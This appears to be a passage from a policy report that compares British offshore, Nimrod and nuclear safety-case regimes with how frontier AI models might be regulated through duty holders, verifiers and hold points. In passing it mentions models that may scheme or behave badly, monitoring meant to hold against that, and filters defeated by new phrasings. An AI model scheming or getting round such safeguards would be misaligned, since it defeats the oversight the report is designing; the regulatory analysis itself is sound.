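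Between 1995 and 1998 ministers added regulations on management, pipelines, design and other matters to those on the safety case. The most contentious were the Offshore Installations (Prevention of Fire and Explosion, and Emergency Response) Regulations 1995, known as PFEER. They came with an Approved Code of Practice, official guidance that a court can take into account. Researchers interviewed managers at 21 companies for HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). More of these managers feared a return to prescription than any other drawback, and they usually had PFEER and its code in mind, not the safety case regulations. One thought such regulations threatened to weaken the safety case itself.

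Paterson finds that the supporting regulations look more prescriptive than they are. They keep some fixed requirements but leave significant questions to the duty holder. Barrell had already rejected the opposite extreme, a regime with no minimum standards in which companies could negotiate everything case by case.

Good practice can also serve much the same purpose as a rule, and unlike a regulation, it can improve without anyone going back to Parliament. In *The Need for a General Duty of Care*, Hopkins (2015) describes how HSE has increasingly relied on good practice to judge whether a company has reduced risk far enough. Hopkins argues that rigs in British waters have better fire protection than those in the Gulf of Mexico because HSE can refuse anything below good practice, but gives no figures for the difference.

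### Rules and safety cases for AI

Buhl and colleagues set out the advantages of safety cases and of specific rules for regulating frontier AI. They see no general answer to which is better, but conclude that the speed and complexity of AI development favour safety cases. The North Sea oil industry is a useful check on their comparison because it has been regulated both ways.

Their main argument for safety cases is flexibility. Officials may not know what to require, and a rule can lock in poor practice once the technology moves on. Offshore experience mostly supports this, since officials spent most of a decade writing the old rules and Cullen still found many of them out of date. But legislation of any kind is slow when people still have to work out what it should contain. The goal-setting regulations that replaced the old rules were not complete until 1998, eight years after Cullen recommended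 them, and the 1992 regulations needed replacing in 2005. The quickest reform was a fixed rule, the one on shutdown valves.

Buhl and colleagues expect outsiders to find rules easier to scrutinise than safety cases, because rules are usually public and fairly short, while safety cases may be long, technical and partly confidential. Some offshore managers had a similar concern about the workforce. Safety cases relied heavily on quantified risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents will happen and how many people they will kill, and these managers feared it was so technical that workers would be unable to take part. Yet public rules had not let outsiders see how Occidental was running Piper Alpha, which became clear only through a public inquiry after the platform had burned.

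Buhl and colleagues are undecided about whether rules or safety cases are easier to game, since companies can exploit loopholes in rules but can also get a weak safety case past a reviewer. In the North Sea, the Department of Energy's inspectors missed plain faults on Piper Alpha under the earlier rules, and in the 2000s HSE found pipes and valves deteriorating on installations covered by the safety case regime. Neither example proves that a company meant to deceive anyone, but in both the documents contained too little warning, and somebody had to examine the plant to learn its condition.

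Buhl and colleagues are also undecided about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Lobbyists may find it easier to influence the writing of rules, but officials who review safety cases have more discretion to do favours and may depend more on the industry's knowledge. Burgoyne's dissenters voiced the fear of capture under the old rules. Woolfson alleged in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy* that companies under the new regime resisted any regulation with specific targets as "old-fashioned" and "prescriptive", and in effect vetoed successive regulations in talks with the regulator. Woolfson was a critic of the industry, and the allegation alone does not establish capture. It does suggest that companies can use the language of goals to lobby against useful rules, a danger missing from Buhl and colleagues'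 comparison.

The offshore evidence is clearest on how much staff and money the regulator needs. Buhl and colleagues expect officials to find compliance with rules easier to check than safety cases, each of which needs its own review. HSE's offshore division grew from about 100 staff in April 1991 to 226 a year later, and aimed for about 400 by April 1994. The government promised to raise its funding from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. Some of this made up for earlier understaffing, which would have needed correcting under the old rules too. Even so, Paterson concludes that a regulator's role is no smaller under safety cases than under prescriptive rules, but shifts to finding what the company has missed.

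Safety cases could also supply the proven practices that Buhl and colleagues want regulators to turn into rules. If several developers showed that a certain way of protecting model weights kept intruders out, the next developer whose system reached similar capabilities would have to adopt it. Feakins and colleagues objected to Clymer and colleagues' plan for "concretising" safety cases because standards are rigid, whereas a safety case should change with the system. The same objection applies to turning proven practices into rules.

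Offshore practice weakens this objection in its general form. Officials turned lessons from accidents into valve requirements, fire regulations and codes, but they did not let those standards replace the safety case. By 2006 HSE considered the understanding of offshore risks mature and encouraged simpler risk assessments where the problem allowed, yet every installation still needed an accepted safety case. The general duty also remained, so meeting the fixed requirements was not enough. The objection has more force against Buhl and colleagues, who speak of replacing safety cases with rules. Without a general duty, a developer that followed the rules would have no legal reason to look for dangers the rules did not cover.

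A rule based on one system may also fit another badly. The 1992 regulations grew out of a fire on a large production platform, and drilling company managers doubted their relevance to drilling rigs. Two AI models with similar capability test scores might differ just as much in the tools they can use and in who has access to each model.

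## Making the developer responsible for the safety argument

Goal-setting law lets a company choose its own safety measures, so it must also specify which company is responsible for the choice. In the offshore regime, this is the duty holder, which controls the equipment and decides whether to pay for improvements such as a better compressor seal. The duty holder also submits the safety case in its own name and can be prosecuted for departing from it. Consultants may draft the entire safety case, but the legal duty stays with the company that hired them.

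Buhl and colleagues say an advantage of safety cases is that they place responsibility on the AI developer, which is best placed to work out reasonable safety procedures. The offshore rule differs slightly because it places responsibility on the company that runs the installation, regardless of who designed it. With AI, the company that runs a model is not always the one that trained it.

### The duties behind the document

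Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* protects a company's own employees. Section 3 requires every employer to conduct its "undertaking" so that people it does not employ "are not thereby exposed to risks to their health or safety". Both duties apply so far as is reasonably practicable. On an offshore platform, the operator owes the section 2 duty to its own technicians and the section 3 duty to the caterers and drillers who work for other firms.

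According to HSE's *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA*, the duty applies under three conditions. The duty holder must be an employer or self-employed. Someone other than the duty holder or their employees must be at risk. The risk must arise from the conduct of the duty holder's undertaking, meaning their enterprise or business, and whether it does depends on the facts. Because the duty concerns exposure to risk, a company can breach it before anyone gets hurt.

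Breaking the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine. Employees also have duties under the Act, so prosecutors can pursue individuals as well as the company.

Hopkins shows that the wording of such a duty matters a great deal. American law also places a general duty on employers, but it covers only recognised hazards that are causing, or are likely to cause, death or serious harm. Hazardous industries rely on several layers of protection. If a company removes one, an accident becomes more likely but usually remains unlikely, so the American duty does not apply. The British duty does apply if keeping the layer was reasonably practicable. An AI developer that relies on several imperfect safeguards could likewise remove one, and a law that applied only when catastrophe was likely would not stop it.

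### Checks around the operator

Since 1996, the offshore regime has required duty holders to have their safety-critical elements independently verified. *Investigation and analysis of ship to platform collision incidents* defines these as the parts of an installation, including computer programs, that could cause or contribute to a major accident, or that are meant to prevent or limit one. For the compressor, they would include the gas detectors and the shutdown valve. The duty holder chooses the verifier, who must be independent enough of the equipment and its managers to judge the equipment objectively. The verifier checks whether the valve is suitable and works, while HSE reads the argument that it will protect the crew.

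The company must consult the crew's elected safety representatives while it prepares the safety case, and must give them a summary that includes any planned repairs and their dates. HSE tells the representatives whether it has accepted the case.

In early 1995, researchers from Aberdeen University carried out a survey for HSE to test how well offshore workers understood the safety case regime. They gave questionnaires to workers on their way to offshore installations and received 1,102 replies. More than 90% of respondents recognised a correct definition of a safety case. Yet over one in five thought HSE was responsible for producing safety cases, and almost one in four thought safety cases were HSE's instructions to companies to make improvements. Among safety representatives, 19% did not know that managers had to consult them, and workers who had never been safety representatives were more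 likely to know this.

That last figure rests on few people, since only 113 respondents were current or former representatives. Many of the former ones had served only before 1993, when companies had little reason to consult them about a safety case. Other answers still suggest that consultation was limited. About a third of representatives felt poorly informed about the safety case, and few regularly used their rights beyond reading it, although more of them helped to monitor whether the company was following it. Of the survey's respondents, 72% felt more confident because every installation would need an accepted case, but some of that confidence may have come from the mistaken belief that HSE had written the case.

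Managers could also be distant from the document. Most duty holders hired contractors to produce the quantified risk assessment, mainly because they lacked the expertise or staff. A company could therefore be legally responsible for a risk while the people who understood the calculations worked for someone else. Some managers then found it hard to accept results that contradicted their own technical judgement. By 1995 many companies were bringing the work in-house, partly because their own specialists understood the business and would still be available to answer questions after submitting the report.

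### A safety case that assumed its conclusion

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot air duct in the lower fuselage. On this account no part of the aircraft had failed, since both the overflow valve and the duct had worked as designed.

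Engineers had built up the danger in stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning system to it in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. From 2002, regulations required a safety case for military aircraft, which should have led someone to consider the three changes together. BAE Systems, the successor to both manufacturers, did most of the work on the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. A Ministry of Defence project team completed it, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

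The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the regulator set up after the review, lists what the authors got wrong about the part of the aircraft where the fire started:

- They credited it with a fire detection and suppression system that did not exist.
- They wrote that the hot duct was in use only while the engines started, though crews used it throughout the flight.
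- They relied on the duct's insulation, which had gaps and was in poor condition in places.
- They put the chance of a fuel coupling leaking at one in a million flying hours, when the fleet had recorded about 30 such leaks a year in the late 1980s.

All four errors made the aircraft look safer than it was. That is partly because the list covers only errors relevant to the fire, but it also fits Haddon-Cave's diagnosis that everyone involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after the fleet had flown for 30 years.

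The checks failed for the same reason. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The hazard that destroyed XV230 was in both groups. At the handover meetings, the company deliberately kept from its customer how much work was unfinished. The project team did not read the reports carefully and later rated the fire risk "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave named eight people across the three organisations as primarily responsible.

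Hopkins uses Nimrod to show that a safety case needs an outside regulator. Nimrod also shows that appointing an independent adviser achieves little if nobody makes sure the adviser does the work. It is a poor test of the duty-holder principle, because the organisation that flew the aircraft did not write the safety case. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that no one at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had helped to write it and that very few there knew it existed. Any of the crews could have corrected the mistake about the duct.

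Haddon-Cave pointed out that railway witnesses had made similar complaints years earlier, at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. An assistant chief inspector of railways told the inquiry that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective".

### Whether arguing for safety misleads the author

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects more generally that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read doubtful evidence in its favour. She wants engineers to look instead for ways the system could be unsafe. Haddon-Cave made much the same criticism of military safety cases, calling them "self-fulfilling prophesies". Leveson also questions whether safety cases have reduced accidents.

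Ryan Greenblatt, who has raised this objection about AI, also complains that some researchers are building tests that could support a safety case if the results were good but would not change anyone's actions if the results were bad. A developer could report every such result honestly and still mislead its readers, because it never planned to act on bad results.

Haddon-Cave nonetheless called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", having the armed services or their regulator, rather than industry, write them, and giving pilots and maintenance crews a major part in the work. He also endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, that authors should argue that "the risks are controlled" and say where they are not.

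A new name would probably have made little difference, since an author can be just as selective in looking for proof that risks are controlled. The Military Aviation Authority still calls it a safety case. Its more useful change was to make the person accountable for flying the aircraft own the safety case. That person must produce a report with a safety statement before flights begin and every year afterwards. Someone free of commercial pressure and pressure from colleagues or senior officers must also check it.

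A better answer to the objection is to give the argument to a reader who does not want it to succeed. Hopkins cites Leveson herself on the importance of this kind of challenge. By the end of March 1995, HSE's assessors had sent offshore companies 588 formal notes about problems that would or might prevent acceptance. In a limited sample of cases, about 10% of notes led to tangible improvements in equipment or management, and the rest led to clarifications or more information. The owner of one drilling rig had not shown that the risks were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading it. After HSE objected, the owner withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

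These figures show that authors overlook real problems and that outsiders can find some of them, but not how many the outsiders missed. Kelly has warned that organisations recognise the skill of building a safety case but often neglect the skill of criticising one, and few people in frontier AI have either skill.

Safety case authors have another reason to be honest with themselves, because under the general duty the operator is responsible even for hazards that its safety case should have identified but didn't. The threat of prosecution adds less incentive when an accident could kill thousands of people and bankrupt the company anyway.

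Greenblatt and Clymer would both rather have AI companies publish reports on the risks they observe than safety cases, at least for now. A company writing a risk report has no claim of safety to defend, so it is less tempted to slant the evidence. But risk reports don't require anyone to show that a model is safe enough before people use it. They make sense if companies will release their models regardless, the situation Greenblatt has in mind. If a regulator could refuse permission to release a model, a safety case would be more useful, because a developer with a weak argument would have to wait.

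### Who the duty holder is for an AI model

An offshore platform has one operator at a time, but control over an AI model can be split among several companies, depending on how people access it.

| How people use the model | What the developer controls | What others control |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's own service | Training, safeguards, monitoring and withdrawal | The users' purposes |
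| Through another company's servers | Training, and the terms of the contract | User accounts, monitoring and shutdown |
| After a customer has fine-tuned it (trained it further on new data) | The original training | The new data and how the model behaves afterwards |
| From openly released weights | The original training and the decision to release | Everything after release |

The offshore rule works well when the developer runs the service. If the model runs on another company's servers, a literal reading would make that company the duty holder, even though it may know little about how the model behaves. The oil industry had a milder version of this problem. In 1995, managers of offshore contracting firms complained that the regulations did not reflect how much design and operation work had moved from operators to contractors.

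The Military Aviation Authority describes two other arrangements used in aviation. In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make a safety argument for their own part. This works because commercial flying has a stable and well-understood setting, which frontier AI lacks. Military aviation sometimes uses linked safety cases. When a contractor test-flies an aircraft after maintenance, the contractor and the air force each own a safety case. Each case must identify the evidence that comes from the other and explain how the two organisations will warn each other of weaknesses.

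Linked safety cases would suit hosted models. The developer's case could cover what the model can do and how training has shaped its behaviour, and the host's could cover monitoring and shutdown. If the host found a way around the model's safeguards, it would have to tell the developer. Without such a link, a developer could easily repeat the Nimrod error about the hot duct, for example by writing that its model only drafts text for people to review when a customer has connected it to a payments system.

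Fine-tuning resembles the later changes to the Nimrod aircraft, which were dangerous in combination with an existing duct. Whoever fine-tunes a model should therefore revise its safety argument, as an offshore operator must after a material change. They would need the developer's evidence, which the developer may regard as a trade secret.

Open release is the hardest case. The Military Aviation Authority warns that claiming an aircraft is safe for all operations in all environments is likely to be unconvincing. A developer that publishes its weights has to claim almost as much, because anyone can alter the model and nobody can recall the copies. Of the four arguments that Clymer and colleagues describe, only inability to cause a catastrophe is likely to work, and the model must remain unable to do so even after determined people have fine-tuned it. The law could not simply pass the duty to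 whoever runs the model next, because under HSE's test, section 3 binds only employers and the self-employed, so a hobbyist running a model at home has no duty under it.

The wording of section 3 might already cover a British developer's decision to release a dangerous model, since releasing models is part of its business. It is much less clear whether the duty would cover harm that arises months later in someone else's product. New legislation could settle this by giving each company a duty over what it controls and making the developer responsible for whatever the other companies cannot check or undo.

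### Verifiers and workers inside an AI company

An AI company's equivalents of the shutdown valve include filters that block requests for help with biological weapons, controls on who can copy the model's weights, and systems that monitor what the model does. A verifier would test whether these work as the safety case describes. An internal team could do this if its pay and promotion did not depend on the model's release, although an outside firm would be more clearly independent.

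QinetiQ's failure suggests that the verifier's contract should require the verifier to read the whole safety case, test the safeguards directly and put any reservations in writing where the regulator or the public can see them. The verifier would also need more access and authority than the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case had.

Software safeguards are also harder to verify than valves. A maintained valve that closes in time today will probably do so next month, but a filter can pass every test and fail a week later because someone has found a new way to phrase a request. Verifiers would have to keep testing the filter for as long as the model was in use, and try to defeat it as an attacker would.

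Worker consultation is harder to copy. After the loss of XV230, a senior RAF commander supported involving air and ground crews in any review of the safety case because they knew most about how the aircraft flew and had the greatest personal interest in its safety. Engineers at an AI company have similar knowledge of their model, and may know that a test was rushed or that colleagues routinely ignore a monitoring alert. But they face little more danger from the model than anyone else, and those who own shares in the company may gain from an early release.

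Elected representatives could still bring out what the engineers know, if the company had to show them the safety case and could not punish them for criticising it. They would also need to be able to talk to someone outside the company, as offshore representatives can with HSE's inspectors. But they could not speak for the people most at risk, as representatives elected by an offshore crew can. Most of the people a frontier model could harm are members of the public, whom section 3 protects but who elect no one to read the safety case for them.

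## Nuclear licence conditions, hold points and regulatory dialogue

ONR reads a nuclear power station's safety case with the safety of nearby residents in mind, although those residents do not elect the regulator. It can stop the project if the argument is inadequate, at several points from the first pour of concrete to the first chain reaction and beyond. Clymer and colleagues, by contrast, tie an AI safety case to one decision, whether to deploy the model.

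### How the site licence began

In October 1957, one of two reactors making plutonium at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire, and neither reactor ran again. According to *UKAEA's first 50 years*, a Nuclear Engineering International history of the state body that ran Windscale, an independent nuclear inspectorate had already been proposed by then, and the fire hastened its creation. Another article in the same publication attributes both the inspectorate and the first licensing law entirely to the fire.

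Parliament passed that law in 1959, and according to Hansard (1959) ministers set it to take effect on 1 April 1960. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* combined it with a second Act and is still the basis of licensing.

The early licensing regime, which followed the Windscale fire, largely left out the Atomic Energy Authority, which had run Windscale. For at least two decades the Authority did not need licences for its existing reactors. Several defence sites came under licensing only in the 1990s, according to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2021), and the Ministry of Defence needs no licence where it controls daily operations itself.

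### The 36 conditions

A nuclear site licence names one company and one site. It has no expiry date, and the company cannot transfer it. ONR must attach whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety, and it normally attaches the same 36, which appear in full in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017). Most set goals. They require the company to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for a task such as training, and let the company decide what those arrangements are.

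The conditions that matter most for safety cases are these:

- **Safety documentation (14).** The licensee must have a system for producing and assessing safety cases for every phase of the plant's life, from design to decommissioning.
- **Periodic review (15).** It must reassess its safety cases systematically, typically every ten years.
- **Construction (19) and design changes during construction (20).** It must divide the work into stages where appropriate, and ONR can require its consent before each one.
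- **Commissioning (21).** Before normal operation, the licensee must test the plant and produce a safety case that covers every change since construction began.
- **Modification (22).** It must classify proposed changes and experiments by their importance for safety, and ONR can halt them.
- **Operating rules (23).** The safety case must identify the limits within which the plant is safe, and the licensee must stay within them at all times.

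Under Condition 23, if a safety case assumes that the coolant in a reactor stays below a certain temperature, that temperature can become an operating rule, and exceeding it breaches the licence. The licensee cannot easily avoid the rule by rewriting the safety case, because that change also counts as a modification.

Other conditions concern how the company is run. Under condition 13, the licensee must refer certain matters to a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including someone independent of its operations. The committee cannot meet without an independent member. The licensee must send ONR a record of each meeting within 14 days, and tell ONR if it intends to reject the committee's advice, and why. Condition 36 requires the licensee to have enough money and staff to run the site safely, and lets ONR halt a reorganisation. Equivalent rules for AI would require a developer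 to tell a regulator before overruling its own safety reviewers or reducing their number.

### Consents, approvals and other powers

The conditions give ONR six kinds of formal power, whose names are easy to confuse. The examples below come mainly from ONR.

| Power | What ONR does with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Permits something that the licensee may not do without permission | Restarting a reactor after a maintenance shutdown |
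| Approval | Fixes a procedure or limit, which the licensee then cannot change alone | A reactor's operating rules |
| Agreement | Lets the licensee take a course of action that it has proposed | Running a plant for longer before its next shutdown |
| Direction | Orders the licensee to act | Shutting down a plant for an urgent safety reason |
| Specification | Brings an optional control into force | Making the licensee refer its operating rules to its nuclear safety committee |
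| Notification | Requires the licensee to submit information | Sending in the safety case for a new plant |

ONR can use several of these powers on one project. It might specify that building a cooling system needs its consent, withhold consent until the safety case improves, and later direct the licensee to stop work because the welding is poor.

ONR often uses a less formal control. A licensee can write into its own procedures that certain work will wait for ONR's agreement. ONR calls this a derived power, because it comes from the licensee's arrangements and not directly from the licence. ONR usually exercises it by formal letter, but for less important work an email or the minutes of a meeting may be enough. Derived powers have no statutory basis. If a licensee ignores a derived power, or if the power gives ONR too little control, ONR can use the powers in the licence conditions.

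An AI developer's safety framework is similar in that the company writes its own procedure for when to stop. But a nuclear licensee knows that ONR could replace an informal hold point with a compulsory one, which is probably much of the reason informal hold points work. An AI developer that drops a voluntary commitment to pause may face criticism, but nobody has the power to impose a compulsory pause instead.

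### One reactor from design to operation

If a company wants to build a power station in England around a reactor designed abroad, the designer can first ask for a generic design assessment, in which ONR and the environmental regulators examine the design without considering a particular site. The process is voluntary, and the designer pays for it.

According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), a full assessment has three steps of increasing detail. If the design passes, ONR issues a design acceptance confirmation, which is generally valid for ten years. The safety case at this point assumes a "generic site envelope", a range of site conditions in which the plant should operate safely. If the company later picks a site outside that range, it may have to do more analysis or redesign the plant.

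A company can shorten the generic assessment or skip it, but ONR must then examine the design during licensing. ONR considers a full assessment completed in advance the lowest-risk route for the project. It calls starting the design review only after entering the licensing process "very high risk", and will not accept an applicant that proposes no early design review.

Next, the company applies for a site licence. It must show that it is competent to hold the licence, that the site is suitable, and that it will control the land for long enough. For a power station this may mean several hundred years, to allow for decommissioning. ONR may ask for a period of "shadow working", in which the company follows its planned procedures as if it were already licensed, so that ONR can judge how well they work. If ONR finds shortcomings, the company can correct them before the chief nuclear inspector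 decides. A company that is refused has no statutory right of appeal, but it can ask for a review of the process or go to court.

The licence does not depend on a finished safety case for construction. ONR sees advantages in granting it early, because the conditions then govern the work that follows. ONR typically sets hold points at these stages:

1. **First concrete.** Before the company lays the first structural concrete for a building that matters to nuclear safety, it needs a pre-construction safety report for that site.
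2. **Fuel and commissioning.** Before it brings in nuclear fuel and tests the plant, it typically has to submit further reports on commissioning and operation.
3. **First criticality.** Before the reactor sustains a chain reaction for the first time, ONR must be satisfied that it is ready to operate.
4. **Later changes.** Important modifications need permission throughout the life of the plant.

For planning purposes, ONR typically advises companies to allow three months for a permission, though the time depends on the request.

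The first hold point covers concrete work, which poses no immediate nuclear hazard. ONR controls such work to "prevent the foreclosure of options". For example, if a building has too little room to keep two backup systems apart, one fire could destroy both. Moving a wall costs little while it is only on a drawing, but once it is built, the company can argue that moving it would cost more than the extra safety is worth.

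### What dialogue achieved offshore

These stages give the company and the regulator many occasions to talk. ONR encourages its inspectors to give advice early, especially when a company may be about to rule out a safer option. But it warns them that contact too early or too often can compromise their independence and lead a company to assume that ONR has accepted an immature proposal. A company should therefore submit a safety case only after its own final committee has approved it. Inspectors sometimes take a mature draft to save time, but they give no formal feedback until the official version arrives, so that the company doesn't use the regulator as a substitute for its own checks.

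Records from the North Sea give a better idea of what such conversations achieve. When HSE assessed the first offshore safety cases, its assessors normally raised concerns informally, then put any that remained in an issue note. Level 1 notes covered problems that the company had to resolve before HSE would accept the safety case, and level 2 notes covered those that might prevent acceptance. By the end of March 1995, HSE had issued 13 level 1 notes and 575 level 2 notes. Companies had resolved all but one of the level 1 notes and all but 42 of the level 2 notes.

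In a limited sample, about 45% of the notes concerned engineering, 40% hazard analysis and risk assessment, and the rest management. Some of the resulting changes were substantial. After HSE asked about a catastrophic mooring failure on one floating platform, the company replaced six mooring lines. Another company brought forward safety upgrades, such as fire protection for structural steel, by up to a year. The major changes that HSE listed cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each.

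*U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) reported that HSE had accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations by the deadline of 30 November 1995 and had refused none. Baily, an HSE inspector who had worked on the assessments, regarded the process as a success. A sceptic could take the same figures as a sign that HSE was unwilling to refuse anyone.

Some evidence supports the sceptic's view. HSE used the number of acceptances against its plan as a main measure of progress in implementing the regime, so every refusal would have looked like a setback. It had accepted only 89 cases by the end of March 1995, which left 136 for the last eight months. Many of those were probably well advanced by then, but the deadline put pressure on both sides, because an installation without an accepted case would have had to stop operating. Many acceptances also relied on companies'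 promises to make major improvements later. When companies submitted safety cases for new designs too late for HSE to influence the designs much, HSE took no formal action.

However, the process gave companies so many warnings that HSE would have refused a safety case only if the company had ignored them all. The process also removed some bad cases before HSE could refuse them. The drilling rig owner that withdrew its safety case and left the British market is not counted as a refusal, though the effect was much the same. HSE thought that companies had also made improvements in advance because they expected scrutiny, but it could not measure this.

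The absence of refusals is therefore weak evidence for either view. The dialogue plainly made some installations safer, but we can't tell from it whether HSE would have shut down a large producing platform whose owner refused to spend the money. A better test is whether companies kept their promises after acceptance, and Baily was less confident about that. By 1996 companies were reconsidering some of the promised measures as market conditions changed and the industry cut costs. Inspectors had already used their legal powers to enforce one commitment, to give people essential information about hazards.

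HSE's position was also harder than ONR's usually is, because it was judging installations that were already producing oil and gas. A refusal would have stopped production and put people out of work. ONR makes many of its decisions before an activity begins, when a refusal delays the activity but does not close a working plant. If a law began requiring safety cases for AI models already in wide use, its regulator would be in HSE's position.

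### The price of caution

A regulator can also be too slow to agree. In 2025 the prime minister asked John Fingleton to lead a taskforce on nuclear regulation that aimed to make building faster and cheaper without compromising safety. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) concluded that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world for nuclear projects, and that both civil and defence programmes had large cost overruns and delays. The review called regulation a central cause of this decline, though not the only one.

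It identified five problems:

- Several regulators oversee each project, as many as six on a single defence project, and none is clearly in charge.
- They often make costly decisions that are more cautious than the risk justifies.
- The law puts process ahead of results.
- Government departments are slow to decide.
- Much of the industry is close to a monopoly, so companies have little financial reason to cut costs or challenge excessive demands.

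Fingleton attributed these problems to a system that punishes failure but cannot reward success. An official who allows an accident will face an inquiry, but one who delays a safe reactor for a year probably will not.

The taskforce wanted a single Commission for Nuclear Regulation to settle major decisions, with ONR normally acting as lead regulator until the commission exists. It also wanted the government to define how much risk is tolerable, and safety cases to return to their "original purpose" as documents for the company's own use. Its complaint about paperwork echoes the Nimrod review, but its account of the original purpose is doubtful. Nuclear safety cases developed under a licensing law, so satisfying the regulator was part of their purpose early on. A safety case can serve both the company and the regulator, and it has to do so when it is used at a hold point.

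The review found that the British nuclear industry has an excellent safety record, but that record cannot show which precautions were excessive and which prevented an accident. The review's main text does not cite the consultation responses behind its findings, partly so that people would speak freely, which makes some of its findings hard to check. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), a commentary from a group of barristers, adds that safety cases will still need enough technical detail to satisfy ONR. It also warns against losing appropriate caution in the drive for efficiency, because a nuclear accident could be so severe, and foresees possible tension between the government and the regulator.

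In March 2026 the government committed to all 47 of the review's recommendations. By August, according to 39 Essex Chambers, ONR had started work with other regulators on the lead regulator model and on a plan for more proportionate decisions. It had also begun to update its guidance and was consulting on new versions of its safety assessment principles, with the final text due in December. These steps did not yet amount to the "radical reset" the taskforce had asked for, and the new commission still needed legislation.

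ONR kept hold points in the licensing guide it issued in April 2026, five months after the review. Most of Fingleton's complaints concern overlapping regulators and excessive caution, which a new AI regime could try to avoid by naming one lead regulator from the start. Fingleton also complains that nuclear companies have too little reason to challenge disproportionate demands. AI developers would probably have the opposite incentive, because they compete to release models first and would have a reason to challenge almost any demand that caused delay.

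### Hold points for an AI model

The stages of a reactor project correspond roughly to training a model, using it inside the company, releasing it and changing it afterwards.

| Reactor | AI model | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| First concrete | Start of a large training run | The weights will be secure, and the training method will not rule out important safeguards |
| Fuel and commissioning | Tests in isolation, then limited use by staff | The safeguards are adequate for each increase in access |
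| First criticality | Wide internal use, with access to the company's own systems | Monitoring and controls will work even if the model behaves badly |
| Later changes | Release, new tools, fine-tuning or weaker safeguards | The earlier argument still holds in the new setting |

Internal use of a model is a closer counterpart to a reactor's first criticality than release is. A reactor becomes much more hazardous when the chain reaction starts, before it has supplied any electricity. Likewise, a model that can change a company's code or run commands on its servers could do serious harm before any customer has used it. A regime with a hold point only at release would not cover this period.

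A hold point before training is justified for the same reason as one before the first concrete is poured. Feakins and colleagues gave the example of a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to follow. Once a developer has spent a large sum training such a model, it will be reluctant to start again, and the safety case will have to rely on weaker evidence.

Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Engineers preparing a pre-construction safety report cannot test the reactor either, but they can calculate fairly well how it will behave, whereas AI developers cannot reliably predict which abilities a larger model will acquire. The staged construction in Condition 19 suggests a partial solution. A developer could stop at agreed points during training, test the unfinished model, and continue only if the results stayed within the range assumed in its safety case.

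Operating rules would also transfer well, and would define "internal deployment", which Google DeepMind's scheming safety case left unclear. Under a rule like condition 23, the developer would have to state which staff may use the model, with which tools and under what monitoring. Exceeding those limits would be a breach, and extending them would be a modification requiring a new argument.

Generic design assessment could save work when several companies host the same model. A regulator would examine the developer's safety case once, for a stated range of uses. Each host would then show that its service fell within that range, as the builder of a power station does for its site. A host that wanted to connect the model to laboratory equipment might fall outside the range and have to make its own safety case.

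The pace of nuclear regulation is a serious obstacle to using it as a model for frontier AI. Three months is short for a power station that may run for 60 years, but it could take up much of the time between AI models. Reviewing an AI safety case every ten years would be useless. An AI regulator would have to work faster than ONR and reserve formal hold points for the most important changes, such as a marked increase in capability or a new kind of access.

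Nuclear licensees sort their own modifications by importance, and ONR concentrates on the most serious. An AI developer doing the same would be tempted to classify a change as minor to avoid delay. ONR deals with this temptation among licensees by keeping the power to demand a hold point even where a company's classification does not require one. A regulator could use such a power only if it were also told about the changes classified as minor.

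### Voluntary testing before release

AISI tests some frontier models before release, which makes it the nearest British counterpart to a regulator at a hold point. Developers give it access voluntarily. AISI can report a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard, and developers may fix it, but AISI cannot require them to delay release.

Generic design assessment is also voluntary. Reactor designers pay for it because a power station will need ONR's permission later, and an early assessment reduces the risk of an expensive refusal. Pre-release testing by AISI gives a developer useful information and perhaps a better reputation, but it does not help the developer obtain any compulsory permission. A developer in a hurry therefore has much less reason to take part, or to delay a release until the testers have finished.

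A voluntary tester also has only the access the developer agrees to give. A nuclear licensee cannot choose what the regulator sees. Under condition 14, it must give ONR a copy of any safety case document that ONR specifies, and at a hold point ONR then decides whether the work may go ahead. A nuclear company can still keep some details from the public, and ONR tells licence applicants to consider security when they decide how much to show on a site map, because the government may publish the map.

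## Reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable

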